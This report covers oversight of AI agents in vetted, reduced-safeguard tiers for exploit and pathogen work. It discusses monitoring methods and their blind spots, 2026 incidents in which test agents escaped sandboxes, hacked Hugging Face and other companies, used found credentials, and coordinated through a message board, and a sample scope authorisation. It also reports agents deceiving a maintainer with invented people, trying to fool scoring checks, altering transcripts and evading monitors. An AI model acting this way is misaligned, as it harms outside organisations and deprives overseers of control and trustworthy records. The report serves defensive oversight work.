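# Overseeing AI agents that are allowed to produce exploits and hazardous biology

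## What changes when dangerous output is permitted

AI companies train and filter their general models so that they will not write working attack code or give detailed help with dangerous biology. During 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also ran programmes that relaxed those limits for vetted customers, mainly security professionals and life scientists. A *misuse safeguard* is a refusal, an account check or a classifier (a program that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them) meant to stop a person from getting harmful help. A *reduced-safeguard tier* gives vetted users access with some of these safeguards relaxed or removed.

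Models in reduced-safeguard tiers often work as agents, running commands, reading files and reaching other machines over many steps with little supervision. Someone has to check what they do. In ordinary use, the checker can simply treat attack code or pathogen work in a transcript as a warning sign. In these tiers the customer has requested that material, so the checker has to look instead for sabotage, data theft and actions that nobody requested.

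### One request, two accounts

A penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their own systems, might ask an AI model for a working exploit for a client's test server. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner has not allowed. If the tester asks from an ordinary account running Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model for general release, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, because classifiers around Fable block penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the tester asks Claude Mythos 5.2 from an account that Anthropic has cleared for offensive work, they can expect to get the exploit. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos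 5.2* (2026), so the difference lies in the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* makes the same kind of comparison, showing four replies to one request for a tool that would bypass an operating system's protection of saved browser data. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, refused with its full safeguards on, and refused again in Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two vetted tiers. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, answered in Daybreak Red, the higher tier. The older GPT-5.5 Cyber refused even in Red. The response a vetted user gets therefore depends on the model's training as well as the tier.

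Now suppose the agent writes the exploit, tests it on the server, and also copies the client's password file to a machine outside the engagement. That copying is *exfiltration*, the movement of data, credentials or model weights to a place not authorised to hold them. It is also a *side-action*, an action with an effect that the task neither requested nor needed. In an ordinary account, the exploit alone would have been reason to stop the session. In the vetted account, good sessions also contain exploits, so only the copying distinguishes this session from a good one.

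### Two routes to harm

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Critical means, roughly, that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes two ways such a model could do severe damage. A malicious person could use it to attack others, or the model could take unauthorised actions on its own. OpenAI notes that the second could happen during internal development as well as after release.

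OpenAI defends against malicious users with refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusive accounts, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI trains it to respect restrictions and adds *misalignment monitoring*, which means watching for model actions that go against its user's or developer's intentions. OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop what looks unauthorised.

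Vetting testers defends against the first route only. A passport check or professional certificate is evidence about the tester, but it doesn't show whether the agent will stay on the test server once it starts work.

Relaxing safeguards against misuse can also remove a barrier to harmful actions by the model itself. A classifier that blocks exploit code blocks it regardless of who wanted it, so it can also stop an agent that has strayed from its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it does not say which safeguard would have done so.

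Either the user or the model can misstate what has been authorised. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, it found that the model accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, a weakness a dishonest user could exploit. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use also caught rare cases in which the model, without any wrongdoing by the user, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

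### The access programmes at the end of 2026

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme is now called Daybreak, and it has had two tiers since an August expansion, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic began releasing one model in two forms with *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Mythos 5.2 has since replaced it as the model for vetted users.

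The cyber tiers below follow OpenAI's help page on Daybreak as of late November 2026 and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier opens up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as malware analysis and patch validation. Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards |
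| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Penetration testing and exploit development, with fewer refusals on general models including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, offensive tools and exploit development |
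| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and the risk for every applicant. Anthropic asks much more of an organisation that wants Red Team Access. A company's own red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses) must prove that the company runs a real security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It must also name its lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review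 every applicant for Specialized Access.

The tester with the client's server would need two approvals from Anthropic, because Red Team Access covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for a client requires separate approval, usually as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished deliverables before the client receives them. By contrast, OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not pass the access on to customers.

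Some organisations will be refused access however skilled they are. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* cites the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a government compels access to them, and it is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use openly downloadable models with the guardrails removed. The complaint has some merit, and it pushes companies to widen the tiers. Wider tiers mean more exploit code in legitimate sessions, and so more transcripts in which its presence does not prove misuse.

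Restrictions on ordinary accounts are loosening too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* allowed general users to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Anthropic runs a separate programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards, which stay in force in every cyber tier. Fable's classifiers send most biology research questions to Opus 5, while approved life scientists may use Mythos with safeguards that Anthropic designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. By November,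 life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A legitimate biology session can look alarming too. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 by having it design binders, the proteins many drugs use to attach to a chosen target. Nearly half of its designs across 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, where 10–15% is typical. One target was a surface protein of Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. An alarm triggered by the names of dangerous pathogens would go off during this work as readily as during an attempt to do harm.

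### What stays in force

Every tier has limits. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data in all of them, along with any request made with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI keeps its usage policies and some safeguards even in Red. Its cyber abuse policy covers dual-use work done without authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization", so the same exploit can be permitted on one server and abuse on another. An overseer who sees only the code cannot tell which it is. They also need the *authorised scope*, the written set of targets, methods, data and effects that a task permits.

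Both companies also leave the relaxed safeguards off by default after approval on most of their business products. In OpenAI's coding tool, the user turns them on for a request, and a developer can specify the tier in each API request. An Anthropic administrator assigns access to particular workspaces or roles. This helps oversight because an organisation that keeps such work in a separate workspace knows which sessions need closer review.

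Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data, and by default it requires human review of automated flags. It usually retains data from Mythos models for 30 days. Some customers with an existing exemption may continue with zero retention, and Anthropic is building a system that would run the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The stated purpose of retention in the cyber programme is to monitor for cyber misuse by bad users, the first of the two routes.

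OpenAI has said more about the second. It monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for misalignment, which takes significant compute, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company also monitors Astra internally, including during training and evaluation. For GPT-6 Cyber, released to some Red customers in November, OpenAI added tighter account security and more monitoring for rule-breaking, The Vanguard USA reported. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Monitoring can fail, however. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI has mostly seen this under instruction, and in its ordinary alignment tests Astra broke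 restrictions less often than its predecessor.

### Four methods of oversight and what each one loses

Methods for overseeing AI agents start from a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. Overseers judge a *trusted model* very unlikely to work against them, usually because it is weaker. An *untrusted model* is capable enough that they cannot rule out deliberate subversion. The models in reduced-safeguard tiers are among the most capable that their makers sell, so a cautious overseer will count them as untrusted.

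In *trusted monitoring*, a weaker, trusted model reviews an untrusted model's work. This depends on the weaker model being able to recognise wrongdoing, which is a fair assumption when attack code appears in a web-design job. When the job is to write attack code, the reviewer has to work out whether the exploit does anything beyond what the tester asked for, and that may take as much skill as writing it. Some reviewing models may also refuse to read the material.

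*Untrusted monitoring* uses an untrusted model as the reviewer and adds checks on it, for instance by showing it known breaches to see whether it reports them. These checks assume that a missed breach is evidence against the reviewer. That holds in a web-design project, where a capable reviewer that approves attack code has plainly failed. In a penetration test, the reviewer may have honestly mistaken the code for part of the job, and the overseer can't easily tell whether the miss was deliberate.

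With *action auditing*, the overseer sends selected actions to a more reliable reviewer, often a person. Human review is slow and expensive, so the overseer needs an easy way to select the few actions worth reviewing. Checking for dangerous content used to work, but in these tiers it flags nearly every action.

*Resampling* draws more candidate actions from the same model to compare with a suspicious one or replace it. In the web-design job, most new samples contain no attack code, so one that does is easy to spot and replace with a harmless one. In the penetration test, every usable sample is an exploit, so the presence of attack code doesn't help identify a suspicious one. Comparing samples can still be useful, but the comparison has to be about what each would access and change outside the request.

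### A worked example with base rates

If exploit code is equally common in legitimate and bad sessions, an alarm that looks for dangerous content does no better than picking sessions at random. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reduced-safeguard tier has 10,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain a side-action, something the agent should not have done. If 90% of both kinds of session contain exploit code, the alarm flags 9 of the 10 bad sessions and 8,991 of the 9,990 legitimate ones. Only 9 of the 9,000 alerts are real, or 0.1%, which is the same as the share of bad sessions in the whole tier.

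Suppose a reviewer checks the same sessions only for whether the agent kept to its authorised scope, regardless of how dangerous the content is. Suppose also that it flags 1% of legitimate sessions, about 100, and 8 of the 10 bad ones. A little over 7% of the roughly 108 alerts are then real. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, the scope reviewer creates 27 hours of work, compared with 2,250 for the content alarm.

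Bayes' rule gives the reason in one line:

*odds that an alert is real = odds before the alert × (share of bad sessions flagged ÷ share of legitimate sessions flagged)*

The odds before any alert are 10 to 9,990. For the content alarm, the ratio in brackets is 90% ÷ 90%, or 1, so an alert leaves the odds unchanged. For the scope reviewer, it is 80% ÷ 1%, or 80. Among ordinary accounts, where perhaps 1% of legitimate sessions contain anything resembling an exploit, the content alarm's ratio would be 90, slightly better than the scope reviewer's. The alarm is less useful here because many more legitimate sessions contain exploits, not because it recognises them less well.

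The content alarm catches one more of the ten bad sessions than the scope reviewer. An organisation able to examine 9,000 alerts properly could reasonably prefer it, but few organisations could examine that many.

How often agents take side-actions is much less certain than the example suggests. During its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught workarounds and similar breaches in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). The true rate may be higher because some breaches may go uncaught, and the rate per session may be higher still because a session may contain hundreds of completions. Rates were also higher in tests built to tempt the model. Help Net Security reported that in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which could be solved only by escaping, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or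 files in 3.1% of cases and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. If one session in 10,000 were bad, fewer than 1% of the scope reviewer's alerts would be real, compared with about 72% if 3.1% of sessions were bad. The rate in ordinary client work is probably somewhere between the two, but nobody has published a figure.

If side-actions are about as rare as the example supposes, reducing false alarms deserves more effort than reducing missed cases, at least for an overseer who wants alerts worth reading. Halving the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the share of alerts that are real from about 7% to about 14%. Catching all ten bad sessions at the old false-alarm rate would raise that share only to about 9%, though it would also stop two breaches that would otherwise be missed.

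## What AI agents did in 2026 when cyber safeguards were lowered

Several times in 2026, AI agents in cyber tests and training runs broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to. The organisations running the cyber tests had switched off misuse safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Reduced-safeguard tiers relax some of the same safeguards for customers, so these cases are probably the closest public evidence of what overseers of those tiers will have to catch.

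### The public cases

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

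OpenAI's first disclosure, in July, prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. It found six runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents acting against real people during one of its evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

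Anthropic's three incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, which runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Models from three other developers also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported one case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed another the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann cites unnamed sources for the details in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until the other developers had disclosed their cases, as Willison (2026) noted on his weblog.

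| Case | State of the safeguards | Boundary crossed | Who noticed, and how long it lasted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Research settings, which often lack the safeguards on public products | Agents reached the internet from runs meant to have no access | An OpenAI team, in late May. Agents kept misusing the same internal service until 5 July | Agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts |
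| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Misuse classifiers, product instructions and reasoning monitors all off | From a sandbox to the internet, then into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face, which cut access after two days. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents got online | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories |
| Anthropic models, from April | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training in place | From a simulated target to three organisations' live systems | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | Agents took credentials and reached several hundred database rows. Malicious code ran on 15 systems |
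| AISI evaluation, 25–28 July | Misuse classifiers off, internet access on | From a simulated network to real people and projects | AISI's security team, on the fourth day. It stopped everything within about an hour | The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Reduced safeguards, internet access on by mistake | A real website that shared a fictional target's name | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | No known effect beyond the site's own data |
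| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Internet access on by mistake | Another company's systems | — | Changes to the company's internal systems, according to unnamed sources |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular, May | — | Three companies' systems | — | Google confirmed the hacks |

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems, according to Dubach, a blogger who worked from Hugging Face's report. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. The two companies realised the next day that they might be investigating the same attack, because both had found the same stolen credentials.

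OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents then generated so much traffic that a shared internal service went down on 4 July. OpenAI found signs that someone had taken administrator rights. It fixed the flaws it knew of and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

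The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know how much the agents had been communicating or did not see why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault and fixed it, but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI lost a good deal of research time because of the break-in. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed its largest run until 28 August.

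### Why the agents kept going

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks that may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways to cheat. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

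Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, and they were looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's scoring program did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some of AISI's agents were in a similar position, because errors in the task instructions led them to believe they could not succeed without leaving the test network. But others left it even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly, so impossible tasks only partly explain the behavior.

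This matters for customers because a penetration test can also have no solution. If the client's server is well defended, the agent should report that it found no way in. An agent that treats this as failure has the same reason to look elsewhere as the agents in ExploitGym did.

### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI claimed on 1 September that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Six days earlier, in its technical report, it had said only that they would have detected it. OpenAI's published evidence covers four safeguards, only one of which is a misuse safeguard.

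OpenAI found that the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' answers to the ExploitGym tasks. In a public product, the agents would therefore have struggled to start an exploit and would have been unlikely to break into Hugging Face. But the classifiers would have been reacting to the exploit work that OpenAI had assigned, without needing to recognise the break-in as a separate problem.

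If OpenAI is right, the higher cyber tiers remove a restraint on the model as well as on the user, even when the user is honest.

The other three safeguards could stay on while an agent writes exploits:

- **Product instructions.** OpenAI's coding tool gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds. In a test that OpenAI wrote after the incident, these instructions and the tool's software could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the rate under research settings.
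- **Automatic review.** A second model checks actions that need special permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.
- **Reasoning monitors.** OpenAI says that the monitors it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

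A customer who runs the model in their own software would not automatically get the first of these, and automatic review is a mode OpenAI recommends to customers. So a vetted customer should find out which of the three will be running before turning off the classifiers.

All of this evidence comes from tests OpenAI ran itself after the incident, when it knew what to look for. It calls the experiments on instructions and automatic review preliminary. It had also used hindsight from the investigation to improve its reasoning monitors at finding this kind of behaviour, which may make the result for the August version look better than it should. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the incident that confirms the claim. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining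 the agents' conduct, but their remit did not include confirming the statements in OpenAI's report.

Detection alone would not have been enough either, because an alert prevents an attack only if someone then stops the agent. The alert of 27 June led responders to the right evaluation, but the evaluation kept running.

The claim is still plausible for an ordinary account, because the classifiers would have blocked so much of the assigned work. It gives much less reason to think a vetted account is safe, because the customer has to rely on the other three. The same reservation applies to Anthropic's similar claim that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its agents did.

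Training also affects whether agents stay in scope. OpenAI later tested models with tempting out-of-scope targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

### What an overseer has to look for

In Anthropic's three incidents, the agents had been told to break into machines and find a hidden piece of information, and they did this on the wrong machines. They had also been told that there was no internet access, and were given no limits on where to look. Because the test permitted the attack techniques, a reviewer had to look for effects outside the authorised scope, starting with who owned each machine the agent touched.

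An agent's own view of its situation is a poor substitute for that check. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Someone who read only its reasoning might have been reassured. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in.

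The people in charge of a test can also be confused about its scope. OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed the internet access in Irregular's tests to mistakes. But *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the access was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. AISI had named the networks its agents could attack and several systems they could not, but had not told them what they could do with the open internet.

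Agents also made heavy *use of credentials they found*. Before the main attack on Hugging Face, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and shared them with the other agents. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. Logging in with a valid credential requires no exploit code, so even a perfect detector of exploit code would miss it. A reviewer needs to know which credentials the customer issued for the job, and should treat the use of any other credential as a breach, even if it was publicly visible.

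*Deception of third parties* was the most serious behaviour in AISI's evaluation. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI had not instructed the agent to deceive anyone and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. An agent's messages to outsiders can therefore deserve closer review than its exploit code, even when they look harmless, particularly if the agent is pretending to be someone else.

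The Hugging Face attack depended on coordination between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent might find a credential, another test it and a third use it. A reviewer reading one session at a time would see only a fragment of the attack, so reviewers also need to compare sessions for shared files, accounts and targets.

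Agents also accepted permission from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and recognised that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Those steps were also side-actions, even if well meant. Only the people who set the task can extend its scope, and a reviewer should not count a message from another agent as approval.

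Reviewers also need records that the agent cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its monitors read.

### How far the evidence reaches

All the cases in the table come from tests and training runs, not from customers' vetted accounts. They often involved very hard tasks and unusually long running times, conditions that customers may rarely create.

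The rates also vary too much to apply to customer work. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. Part of the gap exists because AISI also counted failed attempts and lesser breaches. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. Even within its evaluation, the actions came from nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs were not independent, because later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

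Some evidence comes from everyday work, though only from use by a developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. In one case, the model tried to clear stuck processes with a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The command timed out before it ran. This happened during ordinary maintenance, so agents can overstep even when nobody has set them a hacking challenge.

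AISI said in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is only mildly reassuring, because such breaches are easy to miss. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins only by reviewing stored transcripts, which it does not have for customers with zero data retention.

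## Writing an authorisation that shows when the agent has exceeded it

A reviewer of a penetration test transcript needs a document to compare it with. Testers and their clients normally sign one, often called the rules of engagement, before work starts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a template in 2008 in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115). The template has fields for the target systems, techniques, schedule, data handling, conditions for halting the test, contacts and approvers' signatures.

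A human tester who finds a gap in the rules usually falls back on professional habit or phones the client. An AI agent may do neither, so its authorisation has to be more exact. The authorisation also has to refer to things that somebody records, or a reviewer can't check whether the agent exceeded it.

### From dangerous content to authorised effects

Here, an effect is anything an action reads, changes, sends or uses up outside the agent's own workspace. To decide whether an effect was authorised, a reviewer needs to know which machine the agent touched, how, when and with whose credentials, and what happened to the data there. The action is within scope only if the authorisation covers all of these. An agent authorised to run new exploits against a listed server can therefore still exceed its scope through an ordinary login with somebody else's password.

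AISI reasoned this way about one of the actions it found in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had used a public service to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. OpenAI reported that AISI still counted the action as unsanctioned because the agent had used real outside accounts and services and the task did not require it.

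The table lists the main parts of a penetration-testing agreement, with credentials as their own entry, each in a form that a program or a person can check.

| Part | Wording that is hard to check | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | "The payroll system" | Each connection in the network log with a list of addresses and ports |
| Methods | "Standard techniques" | Each command with a list of permitted kinds of test and a cap on requests per second |
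| Credentials | "Access as needed" | Each login with a list of accounts the client issued |
| Data handling | "Treat data responsibly" | Records read and files copied with a list of permitted records and one approved folder |
| Times | "Out of hours" | The time of each action with fixed dates and hours in a named time zone |
| Stop conditions | "Stop if there are problems" | The time of a measurable trigger, such as a failed health check, with the time of the agent's last action |
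| Contacts | "Keep us informed" | Each approval with the names of the people entitled to give it |

A simple program can check whether the agent kept to its authorised targets, credentials and times. Checking methods is harder because one command can serve several purposes, so someone who understands the code may have to decide whether a particular use was authorised. Network rules and restricted credentials can enforce some of these limits directly, but the people who set them up still need the list of limits.

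### A sample authorisation

Pellworth, a fictional manufacturer, wants to test its payroll application. The application runs on a web server called PAY-WEB and a database server called PAY-DB, and it holds real employees' records. Pellworth has added records for five made-up employees for the test. A real authorisation would give names and phone numbers where this one gives job titles.

*Authorisation PT-014: security test of the Pellworth payroll application*

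1. Purpose. The agent will try to find out whether a person without payroll access can read or change pay records. A report that it found no way in completes the task.
2. Authority. Pellworth owns both hosts. The head of IT authorises the test of the hosts, and the head of payroll authorises the use of the records in clause 6. The testing firm will run one agent, which may not start or instruct others.
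3. Targets. PAY-WEB at 192.0.2.10, port 443. PAY-DB at 192.0.2.11, port 5432.
4. Methods. The agent may scan the two hosts, test the application by hand or with tools, and write exploits and run them against the two hosts. It may send no more than 20 requests per second. It may create temporary files on the hosts and must remove them by the end of each session. It may not overload a host, guess staff passwords or contact anyone except the lead tester.
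5. Credentials. The agent may use the accounts pt-visitor and pt-clerk. If it finds another password, key or token, it records the location and does not use it.
6. Data. The agent may read and change the records of test employees 9001 to 9005. If it reaches anyone else's record, it notes the table and the number of rows, copies nothing and stops. It keeps all evidence in the folder PT-014 on the testing firm's server. The firm deletes the folder 30 days after delivering its report.
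7. Internet. The agent may read public web pages through the testing firm's proxy. It may not create accounts, post, upload or send messages.
8. Times. 20:00 to midnight, London time, from Monday 11 to Friday 15 January 2027.
9. Stop conditions. The agent stops, and the lead tester phones the head of IT, if the application fails two health checks in a row, if the agent reaches a real employee's record, or if either of them sees signs of another intruder.
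10. Deliverables. A report, a working exploit for each flaw, and a list of every change the agent made to either host.
11. Everything else. The agent may do nothing that this authorisation does not list, even if it believes that a system is simulated. It may ask the lead tester for more. Only the people named in clause 2 can grant it, each for their own area, in a numbered amendment. Silence, automated replies and messages from other agents do not count as approval.
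12. Contacts. The lead tester, the head of IT and the head of payroll, all reachable by phone during test hours.

Parts of this authorisation might seem unnecessary between two human professionals. The second sentence of clause 1 is there because agents in the Hugging Face case kept looking for other routes when their tasks had no solution. The limits on other agents in clauses 2 and 11 are there because one agent in the same case took another's message as permission.

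### Six actions under the sample

| What the agent does | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a new exploit on PAY-WEB through port 443 at 21:00 on Tuesday. The exploit would also work against other companies that use the same software | Permitted | Clauses 3, 4 and 8 cover the target, method and time |
| Finds the address of the supplier that prints Pellworth's payslips, and scans the supplier's server | Forbidden | The server is not in clause 3 |
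| Logs in to PAY-DB with an administrator's password that it found in a file on PAY-WEB | Forbidden without an amendment | Clause 5 |
| Copies one real employee's payslip into the evidence folder to prove that a flaw works | Forbidden | Clause 6 |
| Downloads a free testing tool from a public site and runs it against PAY-WEB | Unclear | Clause 4 allows tools and clause 7 allows reading web pages, but neither mentions downloading software |
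| Changes a test employee's bank details, which makes the application email a payroll clerk | Unclear | Clause 6 allows the change, but clause 4 rules out contacting people |

The permitted action produces the most dangerous item in the table, a working exploit that could harm other companies. An alarm that searches for attack code would rate the payslip copy as trivial.

The ruling on the discovered password is the one a professional tester is most likely to dispute. Real intruders reuse the passwords they find, so a client who forbids this learns less about how far an intruder could get. But an administrator's password may open many systems besides PAY-DB, and the person who signed the authorisation did not know that the agent would find it. Pellworth can settle the matter by amending the authorisation to allow this password on PAY-DB only.

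OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case in a simulation of ordinary office work. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, though nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the token. OpenAI's monitor rated this at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the level for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

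A reviewer should treat the two unclear actions as unapproved, and Pellworth should then fix the wording, for example by redirecting the application's emails to a test mailbox and permitting the agent to trigger them. Vague wording that nobody fixes can add many false alerts. In the earlier invented tier of 10,000 sessions, the scope reviewer raised about 108 alerts, of which 8 were real. If unclear clauses led it to flag another 2% of legitimate sessions, it would raise about 308 alerts, and the share that were real would fall from just over 7% to under 3%.

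### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI has measured how much a single sentence in the scope can change an agent's behaviour. After its July incident, it built an evaluation around *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker gets malicious code into software that the real target will later install (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The model was placed in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the result of every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model itself would do.

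AISI ran 100 AI-written scenarios five times each, with up to 200 turns per run. Most runs began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces an agent's earlier record when that record grows too long to keep. In one scenario, the summary described more than 19 hours of failed attempts to read a file on a server. The instructions put two address ranges in scope and ruled out the agent's own range and the server that scored the challenge, but neither list included the public internet.

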